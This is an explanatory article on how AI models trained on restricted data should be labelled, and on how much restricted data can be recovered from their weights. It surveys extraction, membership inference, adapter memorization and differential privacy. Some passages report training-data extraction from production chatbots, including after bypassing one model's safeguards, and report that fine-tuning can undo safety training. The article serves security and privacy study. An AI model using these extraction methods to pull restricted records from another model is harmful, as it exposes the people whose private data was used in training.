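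*AI Data Security* (2025), from the National Security Agency and several other US and allied agencies, recommends that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data. If "input data" includes training data, this is the high-water-mark rule applied to answers, but the recommendation doesn't distinguish training data from prompts. *Securing Sensitive AI*, from the vendor Everforth ECS, says without qualification that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification. That is one company's reading, and there appears to be no official public guidance on how to classify weights.

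The derivative rule is hard to apply to weights because it depends on what the new material reveals. If the analyst's briefing uses only the unclassified paragraphs of a secret report, it can be unclassified. The analyst can judge this because the report marks each paragraph separately and a person can read the briefing. Nobody can read billions of weights and certify that they contain only information from the unclassified paragraphs. An agency therefore has to label a model by its sources, and the high-water-mark rule is the natural choice.

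The order also allows a collection to carry a higher label than any of its sources. Under classification by compilation, a collection of unclassified items may be classified if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. For example, a ship's food orders, its crew's leave dates and a port's berth schedule might each be harmless but together show when the ship will sail.

The lattice alone can't account for what a reader could infer by combining files. It labels three public files together as public, however much they reveal in combination. For a model, the high-water-mark rule may therefore be too lenient about inferences from public files. It may also be too strict about small flows from secret ones. A post on a Canisius University blog considers a model trained at the Secret level that gives an answer which a Top Secret model classifies as Top Secret. The post concludes that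 the Secret model would then be Top Secret, and that its operators would have to take it offline immediately. In that case the label depends on what the model can produce, and the operators learn the correct label only after the model has produced Top Secret output.

### What the strict rule costs

The usual alternatives to the strict rule try to detect secrets in a model's answers. Data loss prevention tools, for instance, search for patterns such as card numbers. Bhatt and colleagues object that such a tool can't determine whether an answer to Bob came from a file Bob may not read. A model might paraphrase a confidential pay policy without using any phrase a filter would match. Checking access lists before training avoids this problem, and an auditor can verify the result by comparing the list of training files with the list of users.

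The complaint is that this wastes data. The four-document example has nine permitted pairs of user and document, and the best single model uses six. C gets no model, and d3 goes unused. The company could use all nine pairs by training one model each for A, B and C, but Bhatt and colleagues consider a model per user far too expensive for a real organisation. People with identical permissions could share a model, but ten restricted domains still allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ access policies, and each policy in use would need its own model to use all the data it permits.

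Over-labelling makes the waste worse. An October 2026 Pentagon memo complained that incorrect classifications trap "vital data in stovepipes" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). An earlier Air Force notice had described frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. An overcautious label restricts only one document on a file server, but under the high-water-mark rule it restricts the whole model if that document is in the training set. One routine memo wrongly marked Top Secret could therefore make a model unavailable to everyone with only a Secret clearance.

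The department's remedy is a pilot program in which AI tools help assign the labels. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that the memo was right about over-classification. But he warned that AI tools could make mistakes faster, and that faster declassification could help an adversary piece together a secret from released fragments.

An organisation could also keep the labels on its files and declassify the finished model so that more people may use it. That would be a much larger decision than releasing an average salary, because the official releasing the average knows exactly which number is being released. For a model, the demonstration that Bell required of trusted subjects would have to cover every question a user might ask.

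## How much restricted data can be recovered from trained weights?

Before declassifying a model trained on personnel files, an official needs to know roughly how much of those files a user could extract from it. Researchers study this as memorization, the storage in a model's weights of information specific to particular training records. Most of this work concerns copyright and privacy rather than security labels, but it is relevant here because a model that has memorized a restricted record answers some questions differently from a model never trained on it, and noninterference forbids that difference.

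### Verbatim extraction

The most direct test checks whether a model will reproduce training text word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Since a model usually picks its tokens at random, a newer version calculates the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying together the probabilities of its 50 tokens. The product is tiny unless every token's probability is close to 1. If each token has probability 0.9, for example, the product is $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the probability is at least 0.1%.

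A model can also produce a training passage without having memorized it, because the passage is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training passages with similar passages that the model never trained on. They gave the start of Wikipedia passages to OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data, and checked whether it reproduced the next 10 tokens. It did so for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the others. So roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length were good predictions rather than memorized text.

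The same comparison can also detect memorized text that no one could extract. For 50-token continuations from books, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assigned such low probabilities to unfamiliar text that a probability of $10^{-27}$ could be enough to show that a passage was memorized. The weights depend on such a passage even though no user would ever see it by asking for it.

### Membership inference

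Membership inference estimates whether a given record was in the training set. A simple version checks whether the model's loss on the record is unusually low. Stronger versions train many similar models, some with the record and some without, to learn what loss to expect in each case.

Researchers often report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

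The attacker needs a copy of the record or a good guess at it, but confirming that the record was in the training data can still reveal something important. For example, Charlie could confirm that a draft letter dismissing Alice was in the personnel files.

### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure the effect of a record directly. Let $S$ be a random part of the training data, $A(S)$ the model that results from training on it, and $M(A(S), x)$ the share of tokens in document $x$ that this model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. The counterfactual memorization of $x$ is

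$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]$$

If models that trained on a memo predict 80% of its tokens on average, and models that did not train on it predict 30%, the score is 0.5.

This score estimates part of the gap that noninterference forbids. Suppose $x$ is a personnel memo and the system satisfies noninterference for Charlie. Even if he supplies the start of the memo and asks for the next token, the memo's presence in the training data can't affect the answer, so both averages are equal and the score is zero. A score reliably above zero for predictions that Charlie can obtain therefore proves a violation.

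A score of zero doesn't prove noninterference. The memo might affect answers to questions about something else, or raise accuracy in some datasets and lower it in others. The score also measures the effect of removing only one record at a time. If ten personnel files contain the same salary table, removing one changes almost nothing, so each file scores close to zero even if the model can reproduce the table. To match the definition, a tester would have to remove or change the whole personnel domain.

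Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Unusual text, such as tables, foreign languages and passages in capitals, had the highest memorization scores, around 0.65. One news report about a school suspension scored 0.28, while stock-market notices written from a template scored about 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39).

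In the news collection, 99.5% of documents scored above 0.1 at some point in training, so by this measure nearly every document left a trace. However, the models were trained for 60 passes over their data and began to overfit after about five, while developers of large models usually make far fewer passes. The method also needs hundreds of models. *TRAP* (2026) proposes a measure for sensitive passages in fine-tuning data that needs only two.

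### From planted secrets to production models

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did much of the early work. In 2019 they planted artificial secrets in training text to test whether language models would memorize them. In 2021 they extracted real training text from OpenAI's GPT-2. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), such attacks recovered hundreds of passages word for word, including rare and sensitive ones. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that the GPT-2 output included personal contact details. By 2023, Carlini and colleagues had shown that extraction becomes easier as models grow and as text is repeated more often in the training data.

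Also in 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues used a simple attack to extract training text from ChatGPT, a production system whose safety training was supposed to prevent this.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that estimates of the share of training passages that models memorize range from about 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and the test. Recent models still memorize training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew its support for a well-known coding benchmark that year after finding that frontier models could reproduce the official solutions almost exactly.

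### How many bits fit in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can store in total. They trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits to specify, so a sequence contains 704 bits. A model that assigns probability $p$ to a sequence can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. Since random tokens have no patterns to learn, any saving below 704 bits must be information the model stored about that sequence.

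As the researchers added sequences, total storage rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with a different family of models.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 29 billion bits. One such model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't memorize most of its training data. But 29 billion bits is enough to store about a billion random eight-digit employee numbers, so the limit on total capacity doesn't protect any particular record.

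Morris and colleagues then studied real text, separating unintended memorization (information about the specific dataset) from generalization (knowledge of the patterns behind the data). When they removed duplicates and used enough data, models reproduced training passages about as often as passages outside the training set, so all the remaining "extraction" was due to generalization.

That eases copyright concerns, but noninterference covers generalization as well as memorization. If a model learned from thousands of personnel files that senior engineers earn about $200,000, Charlie can get that figure from it even though it may not have memorized any one salary. Tests that check only for memorized records can therefore miss much of what a model learned from restricted data.

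### Text that appears many times

Popular books show how much a model can memorize when text is repeated. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from a collection that several developers had used for training. They moved through each book a few characters at a time and measured what share of it they could extract in 50-token pieces.

Most models had memorized very little of most books. About 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole collection could be extracted from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but that model had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. About 91% of the Harry Potter book was in passages the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel from the same collection. Given only the first few words, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole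 Harry Potter book. A low average extraction rate would therefore be poor evidence that a particular restricted file is safe.

The researchers checked for false alarms by running the same test on books published after the model was trained. They extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also extracted mainly quotations from a model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, presumably because those quotations appeared elsewhere in its training data.

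The amount of text that can be extracted also depends on how much of it the tester already has. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. If Charlie has the public half of a report, he may be able to extract more of the restricted half than a tester using short prompts could.

Safeguards on a chat service reduce this kind of leak but don't reliably stop it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. The best runs on Harry Potter recovered 76.8% of the book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to bypass any refusal, and 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, with 4.0% of the book recovered. Most experiments on other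 books recovered no more than 10%. The settings differed between systems, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies.

Text that appears many times in a company's files, such as a salary table pasted into dozens of emails or a confidential clause in every contract, is easier to recover from trained weights than a memo that appears only once.

### Records that appear once

Models reproduce text verbatim much less often when it appears only a few times in the training data. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), a position paper, argues that researchers have overestimated the risk of verbatim copying, especially for pretraining text that appears fewer than four times. The paper may be right about that, but a record can influence a model even when it can't be extracted.

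Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence on this question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to run a strong attack that compares each target model with 128 others. When models made one pass over a standard amount of web text, the attack's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

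Repeated passes made the records easier to detect. For one small model, two passes over half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it. A larger model reached 0.797 after ten passes. Long records and those seen late in training tended to be easier to detect.

The researchers also tried to extract the records their test had flagged. Of the 1,000 records the test marked most confidently as training data, 713 were. Yet extracting even the easiest of these with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Hayes and colleagues conclude that membership inference and extraction detect different signals. A company that tested only for extraction would have found nothing wrong with this model, although hundreds of individual records had detectably changed it.

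The amount of training data also affects how well a simple loss-based test works. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the test's score, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They checked the formula on a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, and the test scored 0.96 with 19 million short passages of training text and 0.55 with 171 million. They predict that the test will fail on the average record in today's large models, which train on at least 100 tokens per parameter.

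This prediction gives little reassurance to a company that fine-tunes a large model on its own files, because the company has very few tokens per parameter and often trains on them several times. The formula comes from models trained from scratch, so it may not apply exactly to fine-tuning, but fine-tuning experiments point to the same conclusion.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin, trained matrices to a weight matrix of the base model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 LoRA adapter has about 131,000 trained weights.

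Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token experiment with adapters. On a small base model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with about 3.95 when all the weights were trained. They estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at least 80 million bits (10 megabytes), equivalent to about three million random eight-digit numbers.

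They also tested how much an adapter stores when trained on an ordinary task. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters to answer questions about invented personnel records, making three passes over 2,000 examples. Most of the questions contained their own answers, so the model did not need to memorize them. But the examples also included secret eight-digit identifiers that appeared only as answers. Each identifier takes 26.4 bits to specify. The last column below converts the average number of bits stored into a rough chance that the model gives the right identifier when asked.

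| Times in the training set | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Approximate chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

An identifier that appeared once in the training data was still practically impossible to extract, but the model was about 20 times as likely to produce it as random guessing would be, which clearly violates noninterference. After 16 appearances, a few questions would probably be enough to extract it.

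The choice of training method can greatly reduce this leak, but it doesn't remove every effect of the training data. Tan and colleagues also used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. This method stored none of the secrets, because the model almost never guessed one and so was almost never rewarded. On arithmetic problems, which the model often answered correctly, the method stored roughly a third as much information about the training examples as ordinary fine-tuning did.

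Studies reach different conclusions about how safe adapters are, mainly because they test for different things. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) looked for copied text in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models and found almost none after LoRA fine-tuning, much less than after full fine-tuning. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) used membership inference instead and reached an AUC of 0.775 under conservative training settings. Its attacks compare the fine-tuned model with the base model. If the adapter lowers the loss on one memo much more than on similar memos, that memo was probably in the training set. Charlie could make this comparison whenever the base model is public and the assistant reveals its token probabilities.

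Fine-tuning can also expose data from earlier training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-grade models to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors, while fine-tuning on synthetic text had much less effect.

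A plot summary gives away some of a book's content, so the models could have predicted part of the overlapping text. But some copied passages ran to more than 460 words, which no summary could supply. The original safety training had apparently made the models less likely to reproduce the books without removing them from the weights. A company that trains its assistant to refuse questions about personnel files should expect the same weakness if anyone can fine-tune the assistant further.

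### Leaks in other words

Exact matching misses a passage if the model changes a single word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) allowed small differences and found that the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages that the model would never produce exactly, it had a more than 85% chance of producing a near-exact version.

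Preventing exact copies may also lead a model to paraphrase its training text more. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a mild intervention reduced a 2.8-billion-parameter model's exact copying, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the training text without being exact copies rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The study measured closeness with an automatic similarity score, which can't distinguish a leaked idea from a harmless resemblance.

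Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case of content spreading between texts when they measured how much training on one document improved predictions on another. Training on one news report of an ice hockey game raised accuracy on a differently worded report of the same game by about 7 percentage points.

This matters more for labels than for copyright, because a copyright holder mostly cares about the wording, while Bob's department cares about the facts. "The engineering team will shrink by a third in spring" may share no phrase with the restricted plan it summarises. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that removing exact duplicates before training won't solve this either, because models can also memorize text without matching it word for word.

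### Does an accurate model have to memorize?

Much of this leakage depends on training choices, such as the number of passes and the handling of duplicates. But Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that for some kinds of data, better training can't eliminate it without a loss of accuracy.

Feldman studied classification, where a model assigns a label to each example. A learning procedure memorizes an example's label if the model it produces gives the right label when the example is in the training set and probably wouldn't otherwise. Feldman's argument assumes that the data has a long tail, with many of the examples a model will have to label belonging to rare types. It also assumes that the other types reveal little about how to label these rare ones.

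Suppose the company trains a model on 1,000 past requests to route new ones to the right one of ten offices. Half of all requests are of common types. The other half are spread evenly over 500 rare types, so each rare type makes up 1 in 1,000 requests. The chance that a given rare type appears exactly once in the training data is

$$1000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{999} \approx 0.37$$

About 184 types will therefore appear exactly once, and together they make up about 18% of future requests. A model that memorizes where each of those single requests went can route the next request of that type correctly. Guessing instead would be right a tenth of the time and lower accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

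Some one-off training examples are mistakes or oddities that will never come up again, and forgetting them would do no harm. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, explains that a learner can't tell these from useful rare examples during training, so it has to memorize both to benefit from the useful ones.

### When irrelevant details must be stored too

In the routing example, the model needs to store only which office handled each type of request, not the name and salary of whoever sent it. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that for some tasks a model must retain even irrelevant details of its training data to be highly accurate.

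One of their tasks is like identifying which department sent a new form with 100 yes-or-no boxes. Each department always fills in 20 of the boxes in its own fixed way, and the other 80 are random. The model isn't told which boxes are fixed.

A model that has seen only one form from a department can't separate the 20 useful boxes from the 80 useless ones, so its best option is to keep them all and count matches. A new form from the same department will match in about $20 + 40 = 60$ boxes, and a form from elsewhere in about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the gap is two standard deviations. If the model had kept only a random half of the boxes to save space or protect privacy, the expected counts would be 30 and 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The gap would shrink to 1.4 standard deviations, and the model would make more mistakes.

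A model needs to store less noise when it has more examples. A random box matches across two forms half the time, so a second form lets the model discard about 40 of the 80 useless boxes. After four forms, only about 10 are left. The details the model must still store are mostly about people or events that appear only once, and these details are often the most sensitive.

The general theorem concerns $n$ records of $d$ bits each. Let $X$ be the training data, $M$ the finished model and $P$ a complete description of the source that the data came from. The conditional mutual information $I(X; M \mid P)$ is the number of bits that the model reveals about the particular records to someone who already knows everything about their source. Brown and colleagues proved that there are tasks in which every learner whose error is close to the best possible must satisfy

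$$I(X; M \mid P) = \Omega(nd)$$

To be accurate on these tasks, the model must contain at least a fixed fraction of all the bits in the training data, and those bits describe the sample rather than the general pattern. For one task, modelled on predicting the next symbol in a text, it must store nearly everything about a large group of records. This applies to any learning algorithm, so methods that limit memorization, such as differential privacy, must lose some accuracy on these tasks.

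The proof assumes that the data comes from many separate groups, a large number of which are represented by a single record. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know the groups' patterns beforehand, since otherwise it could ignore the training data. Finally, the groups must be independent of each other. Brown and colleagues admit that this is a big simplification for natural language, where knowledge of one topic often helps with another, but they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without independence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such theorems extend to typical datasets.

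The theorem also measures the information the weights contain, which may be more than an attacker with limited computing power can extract. The researchers recovered single records from simple classifiers they had trained on artificial data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work on a large language model.

### Accurate for whom?

Both arguments are about a model that must perform well on the same mix of cases it trained on, including the rare ones. If the company wants one set of weights that answers unusual personnel questions nearly as well as possible, and its files resemble the data in the theorems, those weights will contain details of individual personnel records. The company then can't give the weights to Charlie without breaking noninterference.

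But Charlie has no right to good answers about personnel files. The company could answer his questions with a model trained only on public files, and Bob's with a model trained on both public and personnel files. Bob's model may have to memorize a great deal about individual employees, and Charlie's may have to memorize rare public documents, but each user is allowed to read what his model memorizes. Neither Feldman's argument nor the theorem of Brown and colleagues rules out such a system, even if every answer is as accurate as the user's permitted data allows. Charlie would lose only the help that the personnel files might have given with his own questions.

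## Can differential privacy stand in for noninterference?

If the company wants everyone to share one set of weights, it can try to limit how much each restricted record changes them. Differential privacy is a mathematical bound on that influence. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for publishing statistics from databases, and it is now the standard formal protection for training data. Like noninterference, it compares a procedure's results on two datasets, but it allows small differences.

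### The definition

Let $A$ be a training procedure. Two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are neighbours if they differ in one privacy unit, which is the amount of data the guarantee covers. The unit might be one record, everything one user wrote, or a whole domain. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

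Suppose the unit is one personnel file, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$. If a model trained without Alice's file would call her pay "generous" 10% of the time, then a model trained with it must do so between 3.7% and 27% of the time. $\delta$ is roughly the chance that the $\varepsilon$ bound fails, and developers set it well below one divided by the number of units.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two useful properties of differential privacy, post-processing and composition. Post-processing means that no calculation on the finished weights can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. Charlie can therefore hold the weights, fine-tune them and query the model as often as he likes. Composition means that the privacy losses from separate uses of the same data accumulate. If the company trains a new model on the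 same personnel files every month with $\varepsilon = 2$, the simplest rule adds the losses, giving a total of $\varepsilon = 24$ after a year.

### Zero leakage means zero learning

Tschantz, Sen and Datta observe in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) that differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$ is identical to noninterference. For larger values of $\varepsilon$, *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) proves that a function is $\varepsilon$-differentially private exactly when it satisfies an approximate form of noninterference, with the same $\varepsilon$, for each row of the database. Wutschitz and colleagues extend the equivalence at $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ to trained models, assuming that each user may read the data they contribute.

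When both numbers are zero, neighbours must produce the same distribution of weights. The company can turn any version of the personnel files into any other by changing one file at a time, and no single change affects the distribution. The weights therefore have the same distribution whatever the files contain, which is what noninterference requires when Charlie holds the weights.

A model that meets this condition has learned nothing from the personnel files. To match noninterference, the guarantee must also apply only to the high data. If the company set $\varepsilon = 0$ for all its files, the model couldn't learn even from the public ones, which noninterference allows it to use. If a model learns from restricted files and Charlie can inspect its weights, its $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ must be above zero.

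### How private training works

The usual method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Without DP-SGD, the public gradient of $-4$ and the personnel gradient of $-20$ moved the toy model's weight from 0 to 2.4 in the first step, with a step size of 0.1.

DP-SGD computes each record's gradient separately and then clips it. If a gradient is longer than a chosen limit $C$, the program shortens it to $C$ and keeps its direction. With $C = 5$, the public gradient stays at $-4$ and the personnel gradient becomes $-5$. No personnel record can add more than 5 to the total.

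The program then adds random noise to the total. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. With $\sigma = 1$, the weight moves to 0.9 on average with the personnel record and 0.4 without it, and the noise typically shifts it by about 0.5 in either direction. Someone who sees a weight of 0.9 can't be sure that the personnel record was there. For a batch of records with gradients $g_i$, the whole step is

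$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \left( \sum_i \text{clip}_C(g_i) + \sigma C z \right)$$

where $z$ contains an independent random number for each weight.

Finally, a program called a privacy accountant computes $\varepsilon$ for the whole run from the noise, the batch size, the number of units and the number of steps. More steps mean a larger $\varepsilon$ and so weaker privacy. Choosing each batch at random lowers $\varepsilon$, because any one record is missing from most batches and an outsider doesn't know which.

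The noise is the same size regardless of how many records a batch holds, so it has less effect on a large batch. Private training therefore works best with very large batches and datasets large enough to fill them.

### What an attacker could conclude

Suppose Charlie thinks there is a 50% chance that a letter dismissing Alice was in the training data. If the letter is one privacy unit and $\delta = 0$, then whatever he observes can multiply his odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the probability he assigns can rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. The table also gives the limit for a starting probability of 1 in 1,000.

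| ε | Highest certainty from even odds | Highest certainty from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

A positive $\delta$ raises these limits a little. *PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest success rate for an attacker who starts from even odds as $1 - (1-\delta)/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

The same $\varepsilon$ protects a long secret much better than a yes-or-no one. If a random eight-digit employee number appears in a single record, Charlie has a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing it from a model trained without that record. Training on the record with $\varepsilon = 8$ and a negligible $\delta$ can raise this chance to at most about 1 in 33,500. So $\varepsilon = 8$ is a fairly strong guarantee against extracting the number but almost no guarantee against confirming a guess about the letter.

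These figures are upper bounds for an attacker who may know every other record, and real attackers usually do much worse. Wutschitz and colleagues note that, in theory, only $\varepsilon \le 1$ might count as meaningful protection, while values up to 10 have mitigated attacks in practice. An official who declassifies a model trained with $\varepsilon = 8$ therefore relies mostly on experience with known attacks, which is a weaker basis than the theorem.

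### One record or a whole domain?

Charlie's restriction covers the whole personnel domain, but a record-level guarantee compares datasets that differ in one file. We can extend the guarantee to $k$ files by changing them one at a time. With $\delta = 0$, each change can multiply a probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so all $k$ together can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is a guarantee of $k\varepsilon$ for the group.

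The domains in the experiments of Tiwari and colleagues contain between 3,000 and 900,000 text samples. With $\varepsilon = 8$ per record, the $\varepsilon$ for the whole of the smallest domain is $8 \times 3{,}000 = 24{,}000$. The factor $e^{24{,}000}$ has more than 10,000 digits, and since no probability can exceed 1, the bound rules out nothing. The actual leak may be far smaller, but we cannot tell from the theorem.

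Guaranteeing $\varepsilon = 8$ for a whole domain requires a per-record $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0027 for the smallest domain and about 0.000009 for the largest. Tiwari and colleagues cite accuracy losses of 1% to 40% in studies that fine-tuned GPT-2 with $\varepsilon = 8$ for single examples. They expect the loss to be drastically larger if the guarantee has to cover a whole domain.

Even a very small group of records can make the guarantee vacuous. If the eight-digit employee number appears in two records, $\varepsilon$ rises to 16 and the ceiling on Charlie's success rises from 1 in 33,500 to about 9%. If it appears in three, the ceiling is above 100%.

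### Fifty domains as fifty units

The company could instead make each domain the unit of privacy, so that the guarantee covers all the data under a label. DP-SGD would then add up the gradients of all the personnel files, clip the total to length $C$, and do the same for every other domain.

Suppose there are fifty domains. Their clipped gradients add up to a vector of length at most $50C$. Training adds independent noise to each weight's gradient, so for an adapter with a million weights and $\sigma = 1$, the noise vector has a length of about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}\,C = 1{,}000C$, which is 20 times the maximum length of the summed gradients. Some of the noise cancels out over many steps, but each extra step either raises $\varepsilon$ or requires more noise.

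Adding more files to each domain would not help. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how the best achievable loss depends on computing power, $\varepsilon$ and the amount of data. It counts data by the number of individuals the guarantee protects, even when each one contributes many examples, so fifty domains of a million files each are only fifty units. To train a billion-parameter model well, the paper suggests collecting data from a billion individuals and using $\varepsilon \approx 10$.

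Better algorithms might reduce the noise, but the guarantee itself also limits what the model can do for Bob. Suppose a model trained without the personnel files answers a question about parental leave correctly 1% of the time. With a domain-level $\varepsilon$ of 1, a model trained on those files can answer correctly at most 2.7% of the time. This protects the policy from Charlie, but Bob, who is allowed to read it, uses the same weights and gets equally poor answers. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 8 lets the model learn the answer, but the guarantee then no longer prevents the model from revealing it to Charlie. As Tiwari and colleagues put it, differential privacy limits every user's benefit from all the protected data, while information flow control lets each user benefit from the domains they may read.

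With a small $\varepsilon$, the model can still learn what many domains have in common. Across fifty company departments, that might be little more than the house style, but across millions of phone keyboard users, it could include most of what the developer wants to learn. Tiwari and colleagues therefore suggest that differential privacy may suit systems with one domain for each of millions of users, where a separate module for every domain would take too many resources.

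### Secrets that cross records and people

A developer can also choose to protect all of one user's text as a unit, which falls between the single record and the whole domain. Zachary Charles and colleagues, and separately Lynn Chua and colleagues, have worked on fine-tuning with user-level guarantees. Another option is the individual prompt, which *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects.

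User-level differential privacy protects the text each person wrote, but a security label restricts who may read a text, whoever wrote it. Many people write personnel files, so protecting each writer separately doesn't protect the domain. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) describes a similar problem in private conversations. A woman tells a friend about her divorce, and the friend mentions it to someone else. Deleting everything the woman wrote leaves the secret in the friend's messages, so a guarantee that compares training with and without her text doesn't cover it.

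Some secrets are known to hundreds of people. Brown, Lee and colleagues mention a company credit card number that employees share among themselves, and the Panama Papers, leaked financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed for a year before publication. Both stayed secret from outsiders, but the group rule protects them very weakly because they appear in so many people's text. Removing duplicates doesn't fix this, because two journalists can discuss the same suspect in different words.

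Differential privacy's guarantee still holds when records are correlated, but it limits the effect of each record, and a fact reflected in several records can have a larger effect. Tschantz and colleagues illustrate this with Ada and her son Byron, who both answer a survey about a genetic disease. The guarantee limits the effect of each survey record to $\varepsilon$, but Ada's genes influence both records, so changing her health status could have an effect of up to $2\varepsilon$. To protect facts with differential privacy, the records need to be independent, which Wutschitz and colleagues consider often unrealistic when people write documents together.

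Noninterference handles this better when the labels are right. If thirty personnel emails discuss the same planned layoffs, all thirty are labeled high for Charlie, and the definition covers them together. The plan loses this protection only if someone also describes it in a file Charlie may read.

### Protecting only the marked text

Most of an email is usually not sensitive, so adding noise for every word reduces accuracy unnecessarily. In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021) use a rule to mark the sensitive tokens and apply private training only to the calculations that involve them. In one test, they treated every digit in a set of Wikipedia articles as sensitive and trained a small network of an older type. Its perplexity was 61 without privacy, 306 with ordinary DP-SGD and 160 with the selective method, at an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.9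 for both private versions.

*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) points out that a perfect marking rule would make the noise unnecessary, because the developer could replace every marked secret with a blank and the secrets would have no effect on the model. With an imperfect rule, selective training treats a missed secret as ordinary text and gives it no meaningful protection. Zhao and colleagues showed that an attacker who can only query the model can exploit this.

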